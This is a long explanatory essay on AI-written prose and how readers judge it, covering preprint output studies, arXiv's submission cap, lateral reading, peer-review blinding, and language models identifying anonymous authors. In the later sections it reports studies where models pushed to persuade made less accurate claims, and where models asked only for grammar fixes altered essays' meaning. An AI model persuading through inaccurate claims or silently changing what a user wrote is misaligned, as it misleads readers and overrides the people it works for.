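Scientific papers are a better test of longer writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from the archives arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

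Nobody had recorded which authors used AI, so the researchers inferred it from the wording of the abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. If the word frequencies in a later abstract were close enough to those in the rewritten ones, they treated the paper as AI-assisted and counted its author as an AI user from then on.

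After that point, authors posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, 53 per cent more on bioRxiv and 60 per cent more on SSRN than similar authors who had not started using AI. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of the increase. An author who posts many papers in a month has more chances to be flagged that month, so some people may have seemed to adopt AI when they were posting more papers anyway.

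They then asked whether elaborate writing was still a sign of good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A lower score means harder prose. Text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65, while text with 25 words and 1.9 syllables scores about 21. The score doesn't depend on what the words mean. As a rough measure of quality, the researchers checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

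Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal when they counted only syllables, counted a type of clause that language models use often, or measured promotional language. They also found it in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference, using referees' scores instead of publication.

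Here too the signal reversed rather than just fading. The method for detecting AI text misses authors who heavily edit a model's output, so the flagged papers probably came disproportionately from authors who edited little. Among these papers, the ones with the most complex prose may have been edited least. Similarly, on Freelancer.com, the best-scoring AI proposals came from the workers who had spent the least time on them.

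A reader could use the reversal only by knowing which papers were AI-assisted. Other readers can't tell which group a complex abstract belongs to, and complexity becomes a weaker sign of quality as AI-assisted papers become more common. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, because referees may be swayed by style. The models in these data are old, too. Kusumegi and colleagues expect later ones to have much larger effects and say that future studies will need to check whether the patterns last.

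### How much of it there is

By 2026 a recent web page picked at random had a good chance of containing AI text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate whether AI wrote each of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. About 10 per cent showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT, though, and among those dated after its release the share was 35 per cent.

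That second figure is less certain because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages are not a random selection, according to the methodology notes for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* A separate 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues, using the Internet Archive, also found 35 per cent for newly published websites. The software wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, an error rate too small to change a figure of 35 per cent much.

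In samples from early 2026, the share was about 9 per cent for .com addresses, 5 per cent for .org, and 1 per cent for .edu and .gov. A page's address is therefore some evidence of whether a person wrote it, but a reader of an unsigned copy doesn't have the address.

Well-written prose from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is still as good a sign of a capable writer as it ever was. A reader would need an archived or printed copy to be sure of the date, since anyone can put an old date on a new page.

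### A limit on submissions

The model predicts that readers will have more to sort through when polished writing is easy to produce, and arXiv's volunteer moderators have had this problem. They check that submissions meet basic standards before the site posts them. In September 2024 arXiv received 20,569 submissions, about twice as many as eight years earlier. In September 2026 it received 40,363, which generated almost 9,000 support requests, Boboris (2026) reported for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

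arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two new papers a month from 1 October 2026, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris called this a stopgap. Before AI, one person could write only so many papers, and moderators could hold back the few people who went far beyond that limit. Now nobody knows the limit. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and a marked increase in dense AI-written ones. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time, which could delay good papers for days or weeks.

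Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, 4 per cent more than in September. But October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose only about 1 per cent, from roughly 1,345 to 1,360. At the pace of the previous two years, it would have risen nearly 3 per cent. One month is far too little to show whether the cap slowed submissions.

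The limit will probably have a modest effect. It applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expected large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. Also, only about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could account for 42,152 papers.

In the signalling model, a cap of two submissions makes each one a sacrifice again, because it takes a place another paper could have had. But capable and weak authors sacrifice about the same amount, so the cap doesn't distinguish between them. It may make prolific authors choose their best two papers, which would help moderators a little.

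A penalty could separate weak authors from capable ones if it fell mainly on weak papers. In May 2026 arXiv said it would ban researchers for a year if they submitted AI "slop". Suppose an author loses 40 from such a ban, on the same scale as before, and moderators catch one weak paper in four but wrongly punish one capable author in fifty. With the tool, a weak author's expected loss is 1 + 10, or 11, which is more than the reward of 10. A capable author's expected loss is 1 + 0.8, or 1.8. Submitting a paper would be a signal again, provided moderators read closely enough to catch weak ones.

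Another of arXiv's changes relied on who vouches for an author. Since January 2026, a new author has needed an endorsement from an existing one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough.

### The people polish left out

Polished writing was always an unfair test of how well an author knew a subject, because it also required a command of English that many capable people lacked. Hanania defends AI prose partly on their behalf.

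The signalling model shows what second-language writers gain from the tool. Suppose 100 of the 300 capable writers are working in a second language, and polishing a text by hand takes them effort worth 12, which is more than the reward, so they don't do it. Readers then see 200 polished texts, all by capable writers, and 800 rough ones, of which only 100, or 12.5 per cent, are by capable writers. Readers who go by polish treat those 100 people as probably weak. With the tool, all 1,000 texts are polished, and readers give each a 30 per cent chance of being by a capable writer.

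The second-language writers have gone from 12.5 to 30 per cent, and the other capable writers have dropped from 100 to 30. This is fairer to capable writers as a group, but readers can no longer tell who they are. Weak writers have gained exactly as much as the second-language writers, whom the old test treated unfairly.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors with Asian names at Asian institutions began using AI, their output grew by 43 per cent on arXiv and by about 89 per cent on bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 24 per cent on arXiv to 46 per cent on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to first language, and more papers aren't necessarily better ones, but the difference is what one would expect if the difficulty of writing in English had been holding people back.

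Having a model polish an essay can also change its meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took 86 student essays from 2021 for or against self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. They asked three small commercial models to revise the essays and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning much more than the students did, and they all pushed the essays in a similar direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

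One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A model that was supposed to fix the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The new sentence is grammatical but contradicts itself, and a reader would naturally blame the student.

In the same paper, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who had a model write much of the text stayed neutral nearly 70 per cent more often. Fewer than 30 people were in that group, and the model was an older one, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Larger models may also be better at correcting only the grammar when told to. But until someone shows that they are, second-language writers who polish a draft with AI have to check that it still says what they meant,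 which is hardest for those who need the most help.

### Turning to substance or to names

Perhaps readers will look at the argument now that they have lost a poor shortcut for judging it. Some already do. *Assessing students’ academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (Martins, 2026) describes a writing course at Lund University in Sweden where a polished final essay no longer counts as enough evidence of learning. Students may use AI but must mark the passages it wrote, and part of their grade depends on whether they can find and fix invented references and misplaced confidence. They also explain paragraphs aloud in seminars of five to seven people.

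Martins looks harder at sources and arguments, but also relies on knowing the students. Martins meets them every week, so a student would find it hard to keep up a false account of how they did the work. A stranger reading an essay online can check its references, but can't ask its author to explain a paragraph.

The 2024 ICLR referees in Kusumegi and colleagues' data are a more encouraging case. They gave lower scores to AI-assisted papers with elaborate prose, so the prose evidently did not impress them, and they were probably not just going by reputation, since ICLR hides authors' names from referees. By 2026, according to an analysis that Abdulhai and colleagues cite, models had written or heavily edited 21 per cent of ICLR's reviews. A referee who leaves the reading to a model can't notice that a paper's prose is better than its ideas. The AI-assisted reviews gave less weight to whether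 a paper was clear or important, and their scores were on average a point higher.

Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have relied more on reputation instead. As proposals lost value, the value of a typical step up in reputation rose from $28 to $46. Employers may have been responding to the large number of applicants as well as to the quality of the proposals, and the site itself ranks applicants largely by reputation. Either way, newcomers are at a disadvantage because they have no record to show. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will also rely on an author's pedigree and institution, which would undo much of what second-language writers have gained.

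Neither dataset runs past July 2024, so both leave open what readers have done since. Several kinds of evidence would help to settle it:

- **Newcomers' share of good work.** If employers are judging substance, people without a record should win about as many jobs as their later performance justifies. If employers are judging names, newcomers will do well on the jobs they get but get too few of them. Freelancer.com already holds the records needed to find out.
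- **Journal decisions by institution.** Researchers could compare papers that turned out equally well, judged by later replications and corrections, and see whether the gap in acceptance between famous and obscure universities has widened since 2022. It would be best to do this separately for journals that show referees the authors' names.
- **The same argument in different forms.** An experimenter could give readers one argument in plain or polished prose, with or without a serious flaw, and under a well-known name or an unknown one, and repeat this every year with new readers. A turn to substance would show up as a growing penalty for the flaw, and a turn to names as a growing bonus for the well-known author.

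The third would also detect the less hopeful possibility that readers have not adjusted at all and still trust polished prose as much as they did when it was hard to produce. Repeat employers find out when a good proposal leads to bad work, but someone who believes an essay about a medicine may never find out that it was wrong, and so has much less chance to learn that polished prose no longer signals what it did.

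## Whether readers judge well without knowing the source

Readers who no longer trust polished writing can study what a text says more closely or find out more about its source. Research on these two habits seems to conflict. Lay readers who study an unfamiliar page closely often trust people they shouldn't, while expert referees who can see an author's name often let it sway them.

### Forty-five readers and three tasks

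In 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that a history textbook for Virginia fourth-graders claimed that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. The textbook's author had done her research online, partly on the website of a group that honours Confederate soldiers. In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew start from this case and ask how people who are good at judging websites do it.

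The researchers recruited ten historians with doctorates and college posts, ten professional fact checkers, and 25 first-year students at Stanford, which was rejecting 95 per cent of its applicants. Each person judged live websites on a laptop while thinking aloud. They were told several times to do whatever they normally did, including leaving a page to look elsewhere.

In the first task, people compared articles about bullying from two medical organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

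The second task used a minimumwage.com article arguing that if the United States raised wages as Denmark has, food prices would rise and jobs would disappear. According to the site, it is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which says it sponsors nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute.

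In the third task, people had five minutes to find out who had paid a legal bill of over a million dollars for nine Californian school students who sued over teacher tenure. It was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| Task | Measure | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying | Average score for judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Minimum wage | Average score before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
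| Minimum wage | Average time to find the institute | 51 sec | 3 min 40 sec | 5 min 18 sec |
| Lawsuit | Average score (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit | Average time to find Welch | 2 min 8 sec | 2 min 1 sec | 1 min 42 sec |

Every fact checker judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Half of the historians could not decide between them, and 60 per cent of the students preferred the College. Fact checkers left the College's page after about half a minute on average to find out what others said about the College. Nine of the 25 students never left the page.

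### Why careful reading misled people

Everything that impressed people came from the page itself. The College's article had an abstract, short headings, a doctor's name and a list of references. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, and one who looked through the footnotes concluded, "I can trust this site." Students liked the layout and the absence of advertisements, and one took the ".org" address as a sign of government funding.

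A serious medical body would probably use an abstract, references and a tidy layout, but so would a splinter group that wanted to look like one. These features therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely help readers tell the two apart, however long readers study them.

Close reading also does not reveal what a writer has left out. The College's article advised schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around any particular group, which sounds fair-minded to someone who doesn't know the research, such as a study that found over 80 per cent of LGBT students had been verbally harassed at school. A fact checker left the article after eight seconds, read on Wikipedia about the College's split from the Academy, and came back a little over a minute later. He then noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and explained that such wording is often code for gay students and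 students of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

The historians' failure is surprising because historians are trained to ask who wrote a document and why. An earlier study by Cynthia Shanahan and colleagues found that historians speculate at length about authors, whereas mathematicians deliberately ignore a paper's author, whom they consider a distraction. But most of the historians in the Stanford study tried to work out the source from the document itself, and the College had written its own "About" page.

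The lawsuit task was the only one in which the students were fastest. They clicked on whatever came up first, and some took Welch's name from a site that a teachers' union had set up to fight the case. Fact checkers spent longer looking through the search results before clicking, then confirmed the name in a second source. One historian went straight to the original court document, as historians learn to do, and spent nearly three minutes in it, but Welch's name was not in it.

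The study was small, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that a larger sample or other websites might have produced different results. Two of the ten historians worked much as the fact checkers did, so habit probably matters more than profession. The scoring favoured people who looked for the source, because most of the points were for identifying who was behind a site. Participants did not have to judge whether higher wages would cost jobs, and a restaurant lobbyist may be right about that. The results are therefore strong evidence that close reading is a poor way to identify a source, but weaker evidence about whether it leads people to believe false claims.

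Students can learn to read laterally, as the fact checkers did. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 first-year students who had six class sessions on lateral reading with 94 whose civics course, under the same instructors, did not cover it. Those who had the lessons were more likely to leave the page and to judge its trustworthiness correctly. The final test came only about two weeks after the last lesson, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasts.

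### When searching makes things worse

Searching online does not always help readers judge an article. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without encouragement to search online first. The researchers used the most common verdict among professional fact checkers as the standard. In most of the experiments, people saw the articles within two or three days of publication, before anyone was likely to have published a correction.

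The table shows how much searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. Same people before and after, articles 3 to 6 months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same people before and after, Covid-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 |
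| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching generally made people more likely to believe articles, whether true or false. In the first and last experiments it raised belief in true articles more than in false ones, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. In the other three it raised belief in false articles more, although two of the increases for true articles were too small to distinguish from chance. In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of the people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed their answer to false.

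How much this matters depends on what share of the articles people read are true. Suppose a reader sees 100 articles, 90 of them true, and searching has the effects measured in the first experiment. The reader will come to believe about six more true articles and fewer than one more false one. If only half the articles are true, the reader will believe about four more true ones and three more false ones. The second case is more relevant because people probably search most often when they are already suspicious.

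In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google results. Those whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites became more likely to believe false articles, but those who saw only very reliable sites did not. People were not randomly assigned to good or bad results, so some other difference between them could explain this. But the search terms suggest how it happened. About 9 per cent of searches copied the article's headline or web address, and 77 per cent of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63 per cent of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did, because only unreliable sites were likely to use the phrase.

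This fits the earlier study better than it first appears to. One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians left minimumwage.com to search for it, but the way she typed the name returned a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. The fact checkers usually searched for the organisation behind a site, not for its claims in its own words, and they ignored most of the results. Aslett and colleagues found that people with weaker digital skills were more likely to search for the headline. Searching can help ordinary people too. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching. Their average score for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, although they had not found the videos very credible to begin with.

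For the unsigned essay on the medicine, searching for the drug's name and "systematic review" would probably help. Searching for the essay's title might find only copies of it.

### The same paper under different names

Scientific referees know their subject well, so they should depend less on an author's name than lay readers do. Psychologists tested this in an experiment more than forty years ago.

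Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, chose twelve articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. The other nine articles went through review as new work, and the journals rejected eight, often for "serious methodological flaws".

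Peters and Ceci thought this might reflect prejudice against unknown authors. But they did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so nobody knows how many of those would also have failed. The journals normally rejected 80 per cent of submissions. If they had decided purely by lottery at that rate, they would have rejected at least eight of nine articles 44 per cent of the time, even without prejudice.

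Real decisions are probably better than a lottery. When the machine learning conference NIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would accept between 38 and 64 per cent of the papers the first had accepted. At those rates, the chance of eight or more rejections out of nine would be between 9 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The eight rejections are therefore some evidence of prejudice, but weaker evidence than one might expect from how famous the study is. The articles had also been in print for up to 32 months when they were resubmitted, which may have made some seem less original.

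Hiding names does not remove referees' other prejudices. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on Peters and Ceci's experiment, Armstrong (1982) remarked that they evidently did not know the "author's formula". Under this formula, which his review of research on journals had suggested, authors get papers accepted by avoiding important problems, surprising results and clear writing.

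*Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals* (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016) describes an experiment by Rebecca Blank in which the *American Economic Review* hid authors' names on every other submission for two years. Hiding names made no difference to authors at the top-ranked departments or the lowest-ranked colleges. Authors in between did worse without their names, in some cases by more than seven percentage points, perhaps because decisions on their papers were the closest. In an older experiment by Michael Mahoney and colleagues, 68 reviewers showed no significant preference for papers from a prestigious university. They did prefer papers in which the invented author cited his own earlier work, so a paper can suggest its author's reputation even without a name on it.

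### A conference with two kinds of reviewer

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a larger trial at a computer science conference on web search. Reviewers were divided at random into two groups of 121. One group could see the authors' names and institutions (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though a few received only three reviews.

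Reviewers who could see names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and four large technology companies. Tomkins and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for a paper's quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and one of the companies by 2.10. A famous author would raise a 30 per cent chance of a positive recommendation to about 41 per cent, and an author from one of the companies would raise it to about 47 per cent.

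Reviewers who saw authors' names gave almost the same average scores as those who did not, so higher scores for famous authors were probably offset by lower scores for others.

The trial has some weaknesses. Reviewers chose which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names favoured papers from top institutions at that stage too. Someone who asks for a paper because they admire its author will probably like it more. The trial also ended before the reviewers discussed the papers or the chairs made final decisions.

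Another problem is that the researchers measured quality by the scores of reviewers who couldn't see names, and two such reviewers often disagreed. The correlation between their scores was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. If famous authors do write better papers, a measure this noisy will miss some of the difference, and the analysis will wrongly attribute that part to their names. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore be accurate judgment. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites published concerns about the trial's design and methods.

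### One paper, a Nobel laureate and his student

Jürgen Huber and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck avoided this problem in 2022 by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, who had 42 citations. The researchers invited 3,300 people to review it for a journal. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5 per cent agreed when the invitation named only Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody, and 28.5 per cent when it named only Inoua.

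People who agree to review a famous author's paper may already admire the author, so the researchers also tested reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name. They randomly gave these reviewers a version that named Smith, Inoua or no author. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent for the anonymous version and 65 per cent for Inoua's.

The text was the same each time, so the name must have caused the difference. Smith's name helped the paper and Inoua's hurt it. Nobody had an independent measure of the paper's quality, so the experiment cannot show which group judged it most accurately, but no reasonable view of its quality could justify all three rates.

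The effect of knowing the source differs a good deal between fields. When an orthopaedic journal sent reviewers an invented study, they liked it more if they could see that two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons had supposedly written it. A study of conference abstracts found weak evidence of bias related to authors' countries and institutions (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*). *The present and future of peer review* concludes that such biases depend heavily on context. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* adds that controlled experiments are few and sometimes reach incompatible conclusions.

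### What a blind referee contributes

A referee can rationally use the author's name. If Smith's papers are usually good, his name is evidence that this one is too. But it is better for the editor to add that evidence after the referee has judged the paper.

Blind reports let an editor count an author's reputation only once. Suppose an author's record makes a paper twice as likely to be good as bad, and a favourable report from one referee has a likelihood ratio of 3. An editor with two independent, favourable blind reports and the author's name can multiply 3 × 3 × 2 to get odds of 18 to 1 that the paper is good. If both referees have already allowed for the name, each report has an apparent ratio of 6. An editor who treats those reports as independent will get 36 to 1, and one who then multiplies by 2 again for the name will get 72 to 1.

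There is also some evidence that blind referees recognise good work. Largent and Snodgrass describe a trial at a paediatrics journal in which authors with more previous publications got better scores from referees who could not see their names, but not from referees who could. The researchers thought the blind referees had noticed that experienced authors' papers were better.

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average they mentioned only two of the weaknesses, and hiding the authors' identity made no difference to how many they found. Knowing an author's name seems to change how referees judge a paper without much changing what they notice in it.

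Hiding names may not make reviews fairer to everyone. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a study in which Tim Pleskac and three colleagues had each of 530 submissions to an academic conference judged both by reviewers who could see names and by reviewers who could not. In *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review*, the researchers say that reviewers who could see names favoured submissions with senior co-authors, while those who could not were slightly biased against women. Only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because individual reviewers are inconsistent.

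Tomkins and colleagues calculate that using four blind reviewers instead of two would raise the reliability of a paper's average score from 0.5 to 0.63.

### AI text that persuades

Most of these experiments used texts written by people. With text from language models, researchers have mainly measured whether readers are persuaded by it, prefer it or can recognise it, rather than how well they judge whether it is correct.

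Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They measured how far people's views moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting it with instructions on how to persuade made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These methods worked largely by getting the models to make more factual claims. But where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

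Most of the claims were accurate, so people who changed their minds were not simply being fooled. But the most convincing versions of the models were, on average, wrong more often. This is what one would expect if readers accept many unsound arguments along with the sound ones, and they have little chance to check claims during a conversation.

The experiment also suggests that people find a text more convincing when it contains more facts, even though they can't tell which are true. Twenty more figures would make the essay on the medicine more convincing, but most readers couldn't say whether any were right.

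### AI text that readers prefer

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon had 28 writers from graduate creative writing programmes compete against three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Twenty-eight expert judges and 131 lay judges compared passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts preferred the human passage 83 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62 per cent of the time. The lay judges preferred the AI passages both times.

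The experts were therefore judging something that lay readers missed, and their preference changed when the writing did. Hiding the source made this possible, since some experts would surely have marked the passages differently had they known it. But a passage of fiction has no conclusion that could be false, so the lay readers were not wrong to prefer the models' passages, whereas they would have been wrong to believe a false claim about a medicine.

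### Picking out the real essay

In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, Hanania tested whether readers could tell his writing from a model's. He wrote two short political essays, then gave Claude and ChatGPT the topic and main arguments of each and had them write their own versions. He asked people on X and Substack to pick the one he had written from the three versions of each essay, so a random guess would be right one time in three.

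For an essay about a Senate candidate in Maine, 67 per cent of 613 people chose correctly. For an essay about housing policy, 47 per cent of 592 did, and 38 per cent chose Claude's version. People who were confident in their answers were right more often, but regular readers did no better than others.

Readers' comments show how they went wrong. Claude's housing essay mocked admirers of El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, in a way that seemed typical of Hanania. Of the 32 people who mentioned Bukele or El Salvador when explaining their choice, 22 had picked the wrong essay. Another reader thought that one of Claude's jokes, which compared a politician to a "substitute math teacher having a stroke", was too funny and too politically incorrect for a machine.

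The participants were volunteers, mostly men who follow one writer, so the percentages may not apply to other readers. They also compared three versions side by side, which is easier than noticing that a single essay is not by its supposed author. Still, knowing a writer's work well did not help, which is evidence against the idea that readers can recognise a favourite columnist without the byline.

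The test doesn't show which essay was best argued. Hanania supplied the arguments in every version, so a reader who picked the wrong one would still have read much the same case.

### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

Labels can change how people see a work. Hanania mentions someone who posted a Monet painting and said it was AI-generated, and people explained why it was worse than a real Monet. Readers also think less of writers who disclose that they used AI. But a label may have little effect on how persuasive an argument is.

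In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the messages were, although nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it.

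Readers gave the same argument about the same weight whoever they thought had written it, but this doesn't show that they judged it well. They had no way to check most of what the messages said, so the source could have been useful information that they ignored. Both labels also described the author as an expert, which gave people little reason to trust one more than the other. When Hahn and colleagues compared a consumer watchdog with a junk email, the source made a large difference to how convincing people found a weak message. A label such as "written by a model that is wrong about one claim in four" would better test whether readers can use information about a source.

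### Who gains from a hidden name

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what readers can check without the author's name. A referee in the right field can check methods, compare results with other work and notice a missing control group, so the name distracts from evidence the referee can judge. A lay reader can make few of these checks, and without a name would probably rely on the paper's layout, its references or how confident it sounds, all of which the writer controls. Hiding names should therefore help experts judging work in their own field and hurt lay readers judging work in an unfamiliar one.

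The kind of information readers have about the source also matters. In the trials of peer review, referees mostly learned from names how famous an author was. Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers looked for a site's funders, its aims and what others had said about its honesty, which are much harder for a writer to control. The students who trusted the American College of Pediatricians did consider the source. One said it "seems like a credible website, run by pediatricians", and another was impressed by how official the name looked. They made a cruder version of the mistake referees make over a famous university, treating an impressive name as if it were a good record.

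Participants in the laptop study saw a misleading source, so the study isn't quite a test of reading without one. They would have been better off ignoring the source than believing it. Nobody read an article with the organisation's name removed. Their trouble judging content makes it reasonable to infer that lay readers judge less well with no name at all, but the study did not measure this.

### The missing experiment

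None of these experiments measures whether hiding the source helps people reach true conclusions. The peer review trials had no independent check on which papers were right, except Godlee's, which counted the errors that referees found but did not include lay readers. The studies of AI text measured persuasion, preference or recognition. Aslett and colleagues used both true and false articles, but they varied whether people searched, not whether they knew the source.

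A better experiment would use claims that were uncertain when someone first argued for them and that good evidence has since settled, such as whether a treatment works. The researchers would collect arguments for true and false claims, some by people and some by language models, and match them for length and polish. Specialists and lay readers would each see a random selection in one of three forms:

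- with no information about the source;
- with accurate information about the source's record and interests;
- with no information, but with ten minutes to search online.

All participants would estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the researchers would score the estimates against what later evidence showed. The claims would have to be obscure enough that participants did not already know the answers and could not find them in the search results.

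If experts do gain from hiding names, specialists should do at least as well without knowing the source as when they know it. Lay readers should do better when they know it, and whether searching helped them would show if they can find out about a source for themselves. The researchers could also test whether readers who do well on human arguments are worse at spotting false claims in AI-written ones.

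A smaller version would add one question to a study like Hackenburg's, which already fact-checked what its models told people. After each conversation, participants could say which of the model's factual claims they believed. Comparing their answers with the fact-checks would show whether the people whose views changed most also believed the most false claims.

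## Whether the author can be identified from the text

Removing a byline hides the author only if readers can't identify them from the text. Referees have always guessed who wrote the papers they review, and scholars have solved some famous cases of hidden authorship by counting words. By 2026, language models could often identify the author from a single text.

### Counting small words

Stylometry, which identifies authors from measurable habits of writing, had its best-known success with the essays that Hamilton, Madison and Jay published as "Publius". Hamilton and Madison left lists of who had written what, and both claimed the same twelve essays. Their styles were similar, and when the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a colleague measured their sentences in 1941, both men averaged about 34.6 words.

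In 1964 Mosteller and David Wallace tried common words instead, such as "upon", "by" and "to". Writers use these without much thought whatever the subject, whereas their use of a word like "treaty" depends on the topic. In writing known to be theirs, Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every 1,000 words and Madison about once in every 5,000. Suppose the word never appears in a disputed essay of 2,000 words. If each man used it at a steady rate, about 0.25 per cent of Hamilton's essays of that length would lack it, against 67 per cent of Madison's. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 270 in Madison's favour.

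Writers use a word in clusters, so its absence from one text is weaker evidence of who wrote it. Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this, combined the evidence from thirty words, and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed Federalist essays. Even for the most doubtful essay, they put the odds at about 80 to 1 in Madison's favor.

They had only two candidate authors, and roughly 100,000 words of known writing by each. Someone who finds an unsigned page online usually has no candidates and no writing samples to compare.

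### Naming a writer from one text

A language model is trained on a large part of what people have published, so it can recall possible authors and samples of their writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave several models one text at a time, without web search or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was the most accurate.

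| Texts | Share whose author Fable 5.2 named |
|---|---|
| Referees' reports for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference | 55% |
| Published referees' reports from the *Nature* family of journals | 78% |
| New research papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 46% |
| Reddit comments | 31% |
| Reddit comments by people with over 500 posts in that forum in a year | 69% |
| Stories by authors without a profile on Goodreads, a book review site | 4% |

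The model can't have memorised the answers to the ICML test, because nobody had published the 15,136 reports or their authors' names. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had helped run the conference's programme and did this part alone to keep the reports private. When he gave the model the conference's public list of 3,672 referees to choose from, it named 76 per cent correctly. The highest possible score was 84 per cent, because some referees had kept their names off the list.

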